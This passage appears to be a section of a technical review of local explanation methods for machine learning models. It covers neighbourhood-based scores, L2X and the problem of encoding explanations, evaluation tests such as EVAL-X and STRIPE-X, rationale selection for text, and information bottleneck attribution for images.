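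Scores from large neighbourhoods approach the global average, while small neighbourhoods contain too little data. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) accounts for both problems in a single bound on prediction error. One term tends to grow as neighbourhoods get larger, because each local model has to cover inputs further from its centre. The other term grows as neighbourhoods get smaller, because they overlap less. This second term has a factor that can rise from 1 to √m, where m is the number of data points, as the overlap disappears.

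The shortage of data becomes severe as the number of features grows. Suppose we have 10,000 data points with independent standard Gaussian features, and the input is at their centre. With a kernel width of 0.5, the weighted data are about as informative as 2,100 equally weighted points when there are two features, but only about four when there are ten.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues observed a similar problem on four real data sets. Narrow kernels predicted a model's behaviour close to an input better than wide ones did, but their advantage was smaller when there were more features. They suggest that distances become less meaningful when there are many features.

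The width can even change the sign of a score. Amoukou and Brunel used LIME to explain a credit risk model, with data on 1,000 people with 20 features each. When they halved the kernel width, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. For image classifiers, *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) found that widening LIME's kernel made its linear models less accurate near the image but better at generalising.

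Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of neighbourhood widths. This takes little extra computation with Neighbourhood SHAP, because changing the width only changes the weights and doesn't require running the model again. A score that stays similar over a wide range is easier to trust, and a change of sign may be informative. On a hot day in the bicycle data, temperature had a positive SHAP score for predicted rentals, but its score was negative when the day was compared with similar days. Rentals increase with temperature overall but fall slightly among the hottest days.

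Regions can avoid part of the trade-off because they don't have to be small in every direction. In function 1, the region with negative X₆ contains half of the data, however many irrelevant features we add. Amoukou and Brunel found that R-LOCO's accuracy on this function stayed between 96% and 98% with 2, 4, 8 or 20 groups. This works because the function changes abruptly at one value of one feature. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that GRANITE may need many regions when effects change smoothly, which makes the explanation harder to understand.

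### From known formulas to trained networks

In most of these tests, the known formula is itself the function being explained. When a network learns from data, knowing the formula behind the data does not tell us exactly what the network computes. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained ReLU networks on three artificial classification tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six determined the correct class. The rest were noise. The share of attribution that each method gave to the noise features was:

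| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |

Dividing the attribution equally among all features would give the noise features 75% of it in the first two tasks and 70% in the third. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's method, multiplies the gradient at the input by a matrix averaged over the training data. The matrix suppresses directions in which the network's output rarely changes, so the method uses global information to refine a local score.

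On the two harder tasks, however, the networks fitted all their training labels, including those that random noise had made wrong, and they may have used the noise features to do so. A method that suppresses these features could then match the formula behind the data while misdescribing the network. Katakam recognises a related problem and leaves misclassified inputs out of the scores, because the network may have classified them using features that don't appear in the formula.

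The test functions have a few regions with simple boundaries, such as X₆ = 0, but a deep ReLU network for images or text can have an enormous number of regions, and their boundaries usually depend on many features at once. In an image, an important feature may be a shape that appears in different places, so no single pixel acts as a switch. Pixel-by-pixel distance is also a poor measure of how similar two images are, since moving an object slightly changes many pixels. For text, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two words.

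The evidence from images is weaker. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues applied Neighbourhood SHAP to a network that classified handwritten digits, and its scores were concentrated near the pen strokes. They then used each method's scores to alter images of the digit 8 and measured how far the prediction moved towards 3. It moved further with Neighbourhood SHAP than with ordinary SHAP, but the difference was not statistically significant. Amoukou and Brunel, and Herbinger and colleagues, tested their regional methods only on tabular data and artificial functions.

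## Explainers trained on all inputs to select features for each one

L2X ("Learning to Explain"), the method of Chen and colleagues, uses the whole data set to train an explainer, a second model that selects k features of each input, where the user sets k. It doesn't need to define which inputs are neighbours, which is hard for images and text. Training aims to maximise I(X_S;Y), the mutual information between the selected features and the prediction, where S is the set of features selected for an input. The objective is an average over the data, but S can differ from one input to the next.

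### How the explainer learns

The mutual information equals the average of log p(Y|X_S) plus a constant, so computing it requires the probability of each prediction given only the selected features. A review of 400 words has about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ possible sets of ten words, too many to estimate these probabilities separately for each. L2X instead trains one more network, the predictor q, which takes x with every unselected feature set to zero and outputs a probability for each class. Maximising the average of log q(Y|X_S) raises a lower bound on the mutual information, the same kind of bound that Gao and colleagues used for global scores.

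Selecting features also causes a difficulty for training, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps by following gradients. A small change in the explainer's weights usually leaves the selected set unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The Gumbel-softmax technique replaces the all-or-nothing selection with a graded one:

1. The explainer gives each feature i a probability pᵢ.
2. For each feature, the method draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and adds −ln(−ln uᵢ) to ln pᵢ. The feature with the highest total is then a random draw from the explainer's probabilities.
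3. Instead of keeping only that feature, the method divides the totals by a number called the temperature and applies the softmax function, which gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1.

If two features have totals of 0.5 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.57 and 0.43. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which gives 0.95 and 0.05. L2X repeats the draw k times, takes the largest weight each feature received, and multiplies the feature by it. The explainer and the predictor train together to maximise the average of

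Σ p(y|x) log q(y|weighted x),

where p(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to class y. Training therefore needs no true labels. Afterwards, the explainer ranks the features of a new input in a single pass, and the top k are the explanation.

### From an average to a choice for each input

Chen and colleagues prove that an explainer maximises the average objective exactly when, for almost every input x, it selects the set S that minimises

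Σ p(y|x) log [1/p(y|x_S)].

An explainer with no restrictions can choose features for each input separately, so it maximizes the average by maximizing the term for each input. For an input x, the best feature set has the highest average pointwise information over the model's possible outputs for x.

The explainer now selects features for each input, but the probabilities p(y|x_S) are still averages over every input in the data distribution that shares the selected values. For example, the loan model refuses one self-employed applicant, who has high debts and unsteady income, because of the income. Over all applicants, the model refuses 95% of those with high debts and 55% of those with unsteady income. With k = 1, even a perfect explainer with exact probabilities therefore wrongly selects the debts, which had no effect on this decision. With k = 2, every optimal set includes the income.

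### The 2018 experiments

Chen and colleagues first trained networks on four artificial data sets with ten features each:

- **XOR:** the class depends on the product of two features, neither of which is informative alone.
- **Orange skin:** the class depends on the sum of the squares of four features.
- **Nonlinear additive:** the class depends on a sum of four terms, each a different function of one feature.
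- **Switch:** the first feature determines whether features 2–5 generate the class as in the orange skin set or features 6–9 generate it as in the additive set.

The score for each method on each of 10,000 inputs was the median rank it gave to the relevant features. L2X did better than LIME, SHAP and three gradient-based methods on the additive and switch sets. It tied for best on the XOR set, and every method was nearly perfect on the orange skin set.

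The median rank cannot show whether L2X found the switch. Chen and colleagues counted five features as relevant for each input, including the switch. A method that ranks the four generating features first and the switch last gives them ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The median is 3, the same as for a perfect ranking.

The other tests used networks trained on real data. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. L2X selected ten words from each review, which had 231 words on average, and Chen and colleagues ran the network again with all the other words blanked out. The new prediction agreed with the original for 90.8% of reviews. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged 500 reviews from the ten words alone, and their judgements matched the network's prediction 84.4% of the time, excluding reviews they found neutral. In a test with a different network,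 L2X selected one sentence instead of ten words. The network's prediction from that sentence agreed with its original prediction about 85% of the time, and the human judgements agreed with the original prediction 77.4% of the time.

In the last test, a network distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s. L2X selected four of the 49 square patches in each image, and the network's prediction from these patches matched its original prediction for 95.8% of images.

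These results show that the selected words and patches are enough to recover the prediction, but not that the network relied on them. An explainer could use the whole review to predict the network's output, then select ten words that suggest the same output. Those words would score well with both the network and the human judges, even if other words had determined the prediction. Chen and colleagues also reported no results for other attribution methods on the reviews and digits, so these tests don't show whether L2X selects better features than those methods.

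### When the choice of features carries the prediction

The explainer has access to the complete input, so its choice of features can reveal the prediction. Suppose an explainer for the selector network shows only X₂ when the output is 1 and only X₃ when the output is 0. The predictor can then tell the output from which feature is shown, without using the feature's value, provided that hidden features are marked with something other than 0 or 1. In the loan model, such an explainer would show debts to every approved applicant and income to every refused one. A self-employed applicant with high debts, approved because of a steady income, would be given the high debts as the explanation.

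The table compares three rules for showing one feature of the selector network. The middle column gives the information, in bits, available to a predictor trained together with the explainer. The last column gives the average pointwise information in the feature's value alone, calculated from probabilities over the whole data distribution.

| Feature shown | Predictor trained with the explainer | Value alone |
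|---|---|---|
| Always X₂ | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| X₂ if Y = 1, X₃ if Y = 0 | 1 | 0.189 |
| X₂ if X₁ = 1, X₃ if X₁ = 0 | 1 | 0.585 |

The second rule reaches the maximum of 1 bit, although the values it shows are no more informative than always showing X₂. The third rule shows the feature that determines the output, but it also reaches 1 bit only because the choice of feature reveals the hidden switch, X₁.

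L2X's theorem doesn't rule out such codes, because its proof uses the same probabilities p(y|x_S) for every explainer. These are the probabilities of each class among all inputs with the selected values. A predictor trained on the explainer's selections instead learns the probabilities among only those of these inputs for which the explainer selects S. Training therefore optimises a different objective from the one the theorem describes.

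*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that this weakness affects joint training in general. For methods that penalise each selected feature, the optimal explainer never selects more than one feature if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. With ten digits and 784 pixels, for example, it can assign one pixel to each digit. When the class is uncertain, different combinations of features can stand for different probabilities. The paper also proves that the optimal explainer omits features that only determine which other features matter, because its choice of those other features already conveys that information.

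They demonstrated the first result by training L2X to select a single pixel from images of all ten digits. Its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, far higher than the brightness of one pixel would allow.

### Training the predictor on random selections

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random selections that keep each feature with probability ½. The selections don't depend on the input, so the choice of features carries no information about the class. With enough data and training, EVAL-X learns the probabilities p(y|x_S) that L2X's theorem assumes.

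REAL-X, their proposed explainer, uses the same idea during training. Its predictor learns only from random selections, so the explainer and the predictor can't develop a shared code. The explainer learns to select a small number of features that let this predictor predict accurately.

The comparison on handwritten digits also included INVASE, another jointly trained method, and BASE-X, a control version of REAL-X with joint training:

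| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most useful because they share an optimisation procedure and differ in how the predictor trains. L2X's 11.4% is close to guessing, but no honest choice of one pixel could have scored well either. EVAL-X is also least reliable for very small selections, because keeping each of 784 pixels with probability ½ almost always leaves between 350 and 434 of them, so its training includes practically no examples with one pixel.

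Jethani and colleagues tested the methods on three artificial data sets in which the eleventh feature is a switch that determines which of two groups of features generates the class. REAL-X selected the switch for every input. L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the data set, and INVASE for 38% to 47%. But irrelevant features made up 3% to 11% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1% to 3% of INVASE's.

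They also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays, some showing an enlarged heart, by whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. The predictors of all four methods were at least 73% accurate, but under EVAL-X the three jointly trained methods fell to between 52% and 54%, which is close to guessing. In these experiments the explainers learned to predict the correct label, not the output of an existing model. A code is equally possible in both cases, but the radiologists judged medical relevance, not whether a particular network used those regions.

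*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) identifies the same problem in joint training and proposes a different remedy, which combines removing features with reconstructing them.

EVAL-X detects codes based on which positions the explainer selects, but it can miss codes that use the features' values. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this on film reviews with a method that takes the model's predicted label and selects the words most strongly associated with it. The method never tests how those words affect the model. With ten words per review, its selections achieved 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough to pass as genuine explanations.

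### A definition of encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a definition that covers both kinds of code. Let E_S be 1 when the explainer selects the set S of features and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the output Y still depends on E_S once the values x_S are known. Knowing that the explainer chose these features then reveals something about the output beyond what their values reveal.

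The third rule in the table, which shows X₂ when X₁ = 1 and X₃ when X₁ = 0, is an encoding explanation by this definition. The output is 1 for three quarters of all inputs with X₂ = 1, but it is always 1 when the explainer selects X₂ for one of these inputs. Showing X₁ as well would remove the encoding, because the explanation would then include the value that determines which other feature the explainer selects.

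Puli and colleagues use a noisy version of the selector network to compare existing tests. ROAR and FRESH remove the selected features and check whether a new model can still predict the label from the rest. They give the third rule a perfect score, since without the feature on the active branch the remaining features carry no information about the output. EVAL-X is more reliable because its highest possible score always goes to a non-encoding explanation. But if the explanation may contain only one feature, EVAL-X scores the third rule higher than the non-encoding rule of always showing X₁.

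Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = average of log p(y|x_S) − α × average of I(E_S;Y|x_S).

The second average measures how much information the choice of features adds to their values, and it is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. On the selector network, it is 0.811 bits for the rule that shows X₂ or X₃ according to the output, and 0.311 bits for the rule that follows the switch. The rule that follows the switch scores −0.415 bits without the penalty and about −6.6 bits with α = 20, the value that Puli and colleagues use. A non-encoding explanation never scores below −H(Y), which is −1 bit here, so any lower score means that the explanation encodes.

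They tested this on images made of four patches, where the colour of the patches on the left determines which of two animal pictures on the right supplies the label "dog" or "cat". The scores are in nats, and −H(Y) is −0.69:

| Patches shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right animal | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
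| The relevant animal only | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it showed the relevant animal without the colour for every image, but in the earlier tests on artificial data, where the number of features was flexible, it selected the switch for every input. Training the predictor on random selections prevents a shared code, but a strict limit on the number of features can still make an encoding explanation the best one available.

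The STRIPE-X guarantee also depends on the choice of α. For any encoding explanation, a large enough α pushes the score below −H(Y), but fainter encoding requires a larger α, so a fixed value such as 20 can miss it. Raising α magnifies errors in the estimated penalty, which can make a non-encoding explanation look like an encoding one.

Encoding can occur without a specially trained explainer. Puli and colleagues prompted Llama 3, a large language model, to judge short reviews containing one adjective about the writer's day and one about a film. A second sentence sometimes stated that the adjectives should be swapped. They also instructed the model to list every word it had based its selection on. For more than 70% of reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. The explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X,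 well below the threshold of −0.69.

### Selecting passages of text

Text classification researchers use almost the same design as L2X to select a rationale, a short passage that supports a label. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) states the usual objective, the maximum mutual information criterion, which is to select the part of the text with the most information about the label. Here the label is normally the correct answer, and the predictor is itself the classifier. Unselected words never reach the predictor, so they can affect its output only through the choice of rationale. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still trains the selector and predictor together with a form of Gumbel-softmax.

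*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) analysed the encoding problem under the name "degeneration" and added a third network to counter it. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that it can arise even when the data contain no misleading correlations. In one beer review, the selector chose only a full stop as the rationale for a positive label. If a selector happens to pick full stops more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", which reinforces the selector's choice.

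They trained a selector to pick 10% of each review without regard to the label, to show how readily a predictor learns from meaningless text. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little evidence of sentiment. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests it had partly memorised its training data.

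Their remedy adds an attacker, a network that selects words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor associates full stops with positive reviews, the attacker can select them from negative reviews. The predictor is then trained to give both labels equal probability on the attacker's selections. F1 measures the overlap between the selected words and those marked by human annotators, with 100 for a perfect match. With about 10% of words selected, adding the attacker raised the F1 score for reviews of hotel service from 33.5 to 47.1. The original method's predictor classified 97.5% of these reviews correctly despite the low F1 score, so accurate predictions are poor evidence of a good rationale.

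A separate criticism concerns mutual information itself, even without encoding. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) consider a review that says the food is delicious and that the writer likes it very much. Either statement reveals the sentiment, so once the selector has found one, adding the other barely increases the mutual information. When they varied how much of the human-marked rationale the predictor received, its performance improved only slowly beyond about 60%. Training then does little to make the selector find the rest. This criticism applies to features that repeat one another, unlike those in the selector network, where X₁ adds more information once X₂ is known.

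They replaced mutual information in the selector's objective with the size of the predictor's internal response to the selected words, since text that a network has learned to use tends to produce a larger response. Combining the two objectives worked best. The F1 scores, with about 15% of words selected, were:

| Reviews | Mutual information | Internal response | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
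| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) addresses the problem that features can have high mutual information with a label without causing it. Its criterion tests whether removing a passage changes what the remaining text implies about the label. This resembles the conditional score, which is zero for a feature that adds nothing to the others. The method improved the overlap with human annotations by up to 10.4% over recent alternatives.

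Human annotations are a suitable standard for finding the text that justifies the correct label, but they are less suitable for explaining a trained network, which may rely on words that no annotator would mark. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), experts disagreed with the passages that such techniques selected to explain predictions about European Court of Human Rights cases. Either the techniques or the classifier's own reasons could be at fault. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that how well a rationale predicts the label on its own doesn't indicate whether emphasising it during training will improve a classifier.

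### Speed, consistency and rare inputs

The main practical benefit of training on all inputs is speed. LIME and SHAP run the model thousands of times for each explanation, whereas a trained explainer needs one pass. Chen and colleagues found that L2X explained 10,000 inputs faster than either method, even counting its training time. Explainers that learn how much noise to add to each feature, instead of which features to select, can also explain an input in one pass.

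A trained explainer also applies one rule to every input and gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same input, while LIME's explanation can change with its random samples. But if the explainer has learned a code, it will also apply that code consistently across inputs.

Because the objective is an average over inputs, errors on unusual inputs barely lower it. In the loan model, where one applicant in ten is self-employed, an explainer that always shows employment status and debts captures 0.9 of the available 1 bit, but it omits the decisive income column for every self-employed applicant. If only one applicant in a thousand were self-employed, the loss would be 0.001 bits, too small for training to correct reliably. A high average score therefore does not guarantee that the explanation for a particular applicant is right, even if the test detects encoding.

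## Measuring information by adding noise to one input's features

Fitting a separate explanation to each input prevents common inputs from outweighing rare ones. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) does this with information bottleneck attribution. The method replaces as much of the network's internal representation of an image with noise as it can while preserving the prediction, then measures the information that remains. The fit uses a single image, but the measurement also depends on the whole data set, which supplies the reference distribution.

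### Replacing activations with noise

An activation is the number that one unit of a network outputs for a given input. In the convolutional networks commonly used for images, the activations of a layer form a grid that follows the layout of the image, with several numbers, called channels, at each position. Let R be one activation, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the data set. The method replaces it with

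Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. The mask value λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at 0 only noise passes.

The mask for an image minimises

cross-entropy + β × information.

The cross-entropy is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability the network gives the target class with the noise added. The constant β controls how heavily information is penalized. Schulz and colleagues start with λ at about 0.993 everywhere and adjust the mask in ten steps, using ten noisy copies of the image each time and keeping the network's weights fixed. They then sum the information over the channels at each position and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

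For the selector network, we can replace features with fresh fair bits instead of adding Gaussian noise. At (1, 1, 0), the output stays certain only if the mask keeps X₁ and X₂, so X₃ scores zero. At (1, 1, 1), the mask can keep either X₁ and X₂ or X₂ and X₃, since both branches give 1 when X₂ and X₃ are kept. Both masks let through 2 bits, but the second gives X₃ credit even though the active branch doesn't use it.

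A score of zero means that the network can make its prediction without the feature, which is how Schulz and colleagues state their guarantee. They add that the network may still use a zero-scored region when no noise is added, and that the method may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class.

### An upper bound on the average

The mutual information between an activation and its noisy version is

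I(R;Z) = average over R of D(P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z)).

P(Z) is the distribution of the noisy activation over all images, which is too hard to compute. Schulz and colleagues use a Gaussian Q with mean μ and standard deviation σ instead. Multiplying and dividing by Q inside the logarithm gives

I(R;Z) = average over R of D(P(Z|R) ‖ Q) − D(P(Z) ‖ Q).

The last term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, and it is subtracted, so the average before it is at least as large as the mutual information. Q also treats the activations in a layer as independent, and the overestimate is larger because they usually aren't.

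The score for one image is a single term of this average. Given R = r, Z is Gaussian with mean λr + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ, so the term for one activation is

ln [1/(1 − λ)] + ½ [(1 − λ)² + λ²(r − μ)²/σ² − 1] nats.

With half the signal kept (λ = ½), the measured information is 0.46 bits if the activation equals the data mean and 1.18 bits if it lies two standard deviations away. The noise is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the activation's distance from the mean.

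This makes the score an approximate version of specific surprise, with Q in place of the true P(Z). If the activation has a Gaussian distribution over the data, we can compare the two exactly:

| Activation, λ = ½ | Bottleneck score (bits) | Specific surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| At the data mean | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Two standard deviations away | 1.18 | 1.58 |
| Average over the data | 0.64 | 0.50 |

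The average is an upper bound, as the derivation requires, but the score for an individual image can be too low. The guarantee about zero scores doesn't depend on the bound, because the formula gives zero only when λ is 0, meaning noise has completely replaced the activation.

The number of bits also depends on β. When Schulz and colleagues increased β a hundredfold in tests on ResNet-50, the average information per activation fell from 0.248 to 0.019. Accuracy in locating objects changed much less, so the ranking of regions is more dependable than the amounts. Comparing bits across images or models makes sense only with the same β and comparable layers, although Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for such comparisons.

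### One image or the whole data set

Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network on the whole data set to predict the mask from an image's activations. This explainer, which they call the Readout Bottleneck, uses the same noise and the same formula for information as the masks fitted to single images, so comparing the two is close to a direct test of local fitting. They evaluated both on ImageNet photographs with two measures.

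The bounding-box measure uses hand-drawn rectangles around the object in each image. If the rectangle contains n pixels, the measure is the fraction of the n pixels with the highest attribution scores that fall inside it. The test used 11,849 images in which the rectangle covered less than a third of the picture.

The degradation measure divides the image into tiles and replaces them one at a time with a constant value, recording the probability of the target class. One run replaces the highest-scoring tiles first, and another replaces the lowest-scoring tiles first. With a good attribution, the probability falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two curves, with probabilities rescaled so that 1 is the network's average on intact images and 0 is its average on fully degraded ones. Using both runs matters because replacing a tile can disrupt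 the network even if the tile contains no meaningful evidence. An attribution does well in the second run if it finds regions that are sufficient for the prediction.

The results, with 8×8-pixel tiles for the degradation measure, were:

| Method | ResNet-50, boxes | ResNet-50, degradation | VGG-16, boxes | VGG-16, degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask fitted to one image | 0.620 | 0.572 | 0.593 | 0.582 |
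| Mask network trained on the data set | 0.484 | 0.536 | 0.437 | 0.490 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.565 | 0.419 | 0.555 |
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |

Guided Grad-CAM, an established method, combines gradients with the activations of a late layer. The fitted masks have a clear advantage on the bounding-box measure and a smaller one on degradation. Schulz and colleagues chose the settings for both bottleneck methods by their degradation scores but used published settings for the other methods, which makes the small lead over Guided Grad-CAM less convincing.

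Local fitting is only one possible reason for the gap between the two kinds of mask, because they also differed in other ways:

- **Layer:** on ResNet-50, the fitted masks act on a later layer than the trained network's masks do. The layer affects both the information estimate and the sharpness of the heatmap.
- **Knowledge of the class:** fitting a mask uses the target class of the image, while the trained network receives only activations when it explains a new image.
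- **Smoothing:** the fitted masks are blurred to remove grid-like artefacts. The paper's text describes the same smoothing for the trained network, but its list of settings gives a smoothing width of 0 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-16.

The second difference affects accuracy. ResNet-50 classifies 76.0% of images correctly without noise, 66.0% with the trained network's masks and 98.4% with the fitted masks. Schulz and colleagues attribute the increase to the removal of evidence against the target class. For most of the images the network originally got wrong, the fitted mask therefore shows how it could have reached the correct answer rather than why it gave the wrong one. Because the network's weights are fixed, training can't create a code shared by the mask and the network, as it can in L2X, but the choice of mask still adds information about the class.

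The trained network is faster because it needs only one pass through the original network to collect activations, whereas fitting a mask takes 100 passes. Sarpong and Commey caution that any learned mask predictor is another model whose validity needs checking. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the fitted masks because they perform better and are more flexible.

### Does the heatmap depend on the network?

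A heatmap can surround the object and still reveal little about the network, since an edge detector might do the same. The parameter-randomisation check tests whether the heatmap depends on the network's trained weights. Starting from the last layer, the experimenter replaces these weights with random ones, layer by layer, and makes a new heatmap at each stage. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

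Schulz and colleagues ran this check on 200 images, comparing heatmaps with a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Randomising the last layer alone lowered the average similarity by about 0.4 for their method, and by more for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, produced similar heatmaps even after much of the network had been randomised. The result for the trained mask network is hard to interpret because Schulz and colleagues did not retrain it after changing the weights.

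An incorrect heatmap can also pass the check, since one that changes arbitrarily would pass. A separate test, Sensitivity-n, masks random sets of n pixels and measures how well their total attribution predicts the fall in the class's logit. The fitted masks did best on both networks when the test masked more than about 2% of the pixels.

### InputIBA and the reference distribution

The choice of layer involves a trade-off between the accuracy of Q and the resolution of the heatmap. In late layers, Q is a reasonable approximation, but the grid is coarse and enlarging it blurs the heatmap. In early layers, the grid is fine, but Q greatly overestimates the information, so the fitted mask removes too much. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show this with a photograph of a broom in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. As they move the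 bottleneck towards the input of VGG-16, the broom fades from the heatmap and the information spreads across the image.

Their method, InputIBA, obtains a mask at the resolution of the input in three steps:

1. Fit an ordinary bottleneck in a late layer.
2. Find a mask for the input, with values g, that makes the late layer's activations resemble those that passed through the first bottleneck.
3. Use g to define a new reference distribution for each pixel, then fit the final mask, with values Λ, by the same trade-off between cross-entropy and information.

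The second step draws its samples from the points within a distance ε of the input, which Zhang and colleagues call the local explanation set. A generator produces masked inputs, and a second network is trained to distinguish their activations from the target ones. This pushes the two distributions of activations closer together.

In the third step, the reference for a pixel with value x is a Gaussian with mean gΛx + (1 − gΛ)μ and standard deviation (1 − gΛ)σ. If g is 0, the information formula is the same as before. If g is 1, the information is zero for any Λ. For a pixel two standard deviations from the mean, with Λ = ½, the information is 1.18 bits when g = 0, 0.50 bits when g = ½ and zero when g = 1. The information penalty for letting a pixel through is therefore small if the pixel matters to the late layer, and is not reduced otherwise. For this reason, InputIBA reports the final mask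 as its explanation rather than the number of bits.

This reference suits the image better, but the upper bound no longer holds, because its derivation requires the same distribution Q for every input. If each image has its own reference, the average can fall below the true mutual information. For example, if g = 1 everywhere, the measured information is zero even if the mask lets nearly the whole image through.

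Zhang and colleagues compared InputIBA with the original method on VGG-16:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Effective heat ratio (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.710 | 0.045 | 0.476 |
| Information bottleneck attribution | 0.713 | 0.090 | 0.356 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 0.133 | 0.283 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.358 | 0.210 | 0.155 |

The effective heat ratio addresses a fault in the bounding-box measure, which considers only the ranking of pixels. A heatmap with a value of 1 inside the box and 0.25 everywhere else gets a perfect bounding-box score, even though it highlights the whole background. The ratio divides the total attribution inside the box by the number of pixels above a threshold, and repeats this for a series of thresholds, so highlighting the background lowers the score. Neither measure can show whether the network relied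 on the object. Schulz and colleagues mention that a heatmap for a locomotive might highlight the tracks because the network uses them.

InputIBA halved the deletion score and located objects more precisely, but it did no better on insertion. In another test, the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels from a smaller image collection and retrained the classifier. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations did slightly better than InputIBA, but smoothing InputIBA's heatmaps removed the difference. InputIBA also works on text, where the original method gave high scores to every word of a sample film review. Zhang and colleagues explain that the original method assumes a spatial correspondence between the input and the hidden layers, which doesn't hold for the recurrent network they used for text. InputIBA is slower, however, taking 24 seconds per image.

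### From mutual information to cross-entropy

Both bottleneck methods start from the objective of maximising I(Y;Z) − βI(R;Z), where Y is the class, but neither calculates I(Y;Z). They use the same kind of lower bound as L2X,

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|z),

where q(y|z) is the probability that the network gives to class y after the noise. The mask doesn't affect H(Y), so maximising the bound means maximising the average of log q(y|z) over the data. For one input with class y*, the average covers only the noise, and maximising it is the same as minimising the cross-entropy, log [1/q(y*|z)].

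With a single input and a single class, however, Y can take only one value, so H(Y) is zero, and so is I(Y;Z) for every mask. If the network gives the class a probability of 0.9 under the noise, the bound reduces to zero being at least −0.15 bits. The fit is still useful because it finds noise that the prediction can withstand, but it measures robustness rather than how much the features reduce uncertainty about the class.

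Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5, which is meant to justify the substitution, states that minimising cross-entropy also maximises I(Y;Z) in a neighbourhood of the input. The proof assumes that every input in the neighbourhood has the same distribution of labels, and that the noisy features Z have the same distribution for all of them. It gives the sample's class a probability of 1 in that label distribution, which again makes H(Y) zero. The theorem is true under its assumptions, but it gives no reason to prefer one mask to another, because every mask then maximises I(Y;Z), including one that replaces the whole image with noise.

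I(Y;Z) is informative only if the neighbourhood includes inputs with different outputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their second assumption fails for adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes designed to alter the prediction. Such examples are also among the nearby inputs that could show which features the prediction depends on.

### Measuring dependence over perturbations

A different approach lets the output vary. It randomly perturbs one input many times, runs the network each time, and measures how strongly the output depends on the perturbation of each feature.

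*Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses perturbations to estimate how much information about each input word a language-processing network's intermediate layers use. The measure is designed to be comparable across layers and models, and the paper applies it to four widely used models and three benchmark data sets. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) notes that the measure gives the size of a word's contribution but not the class it supports, and that it doesn't capture relationships between words. The later paper extends the measure to cover both.

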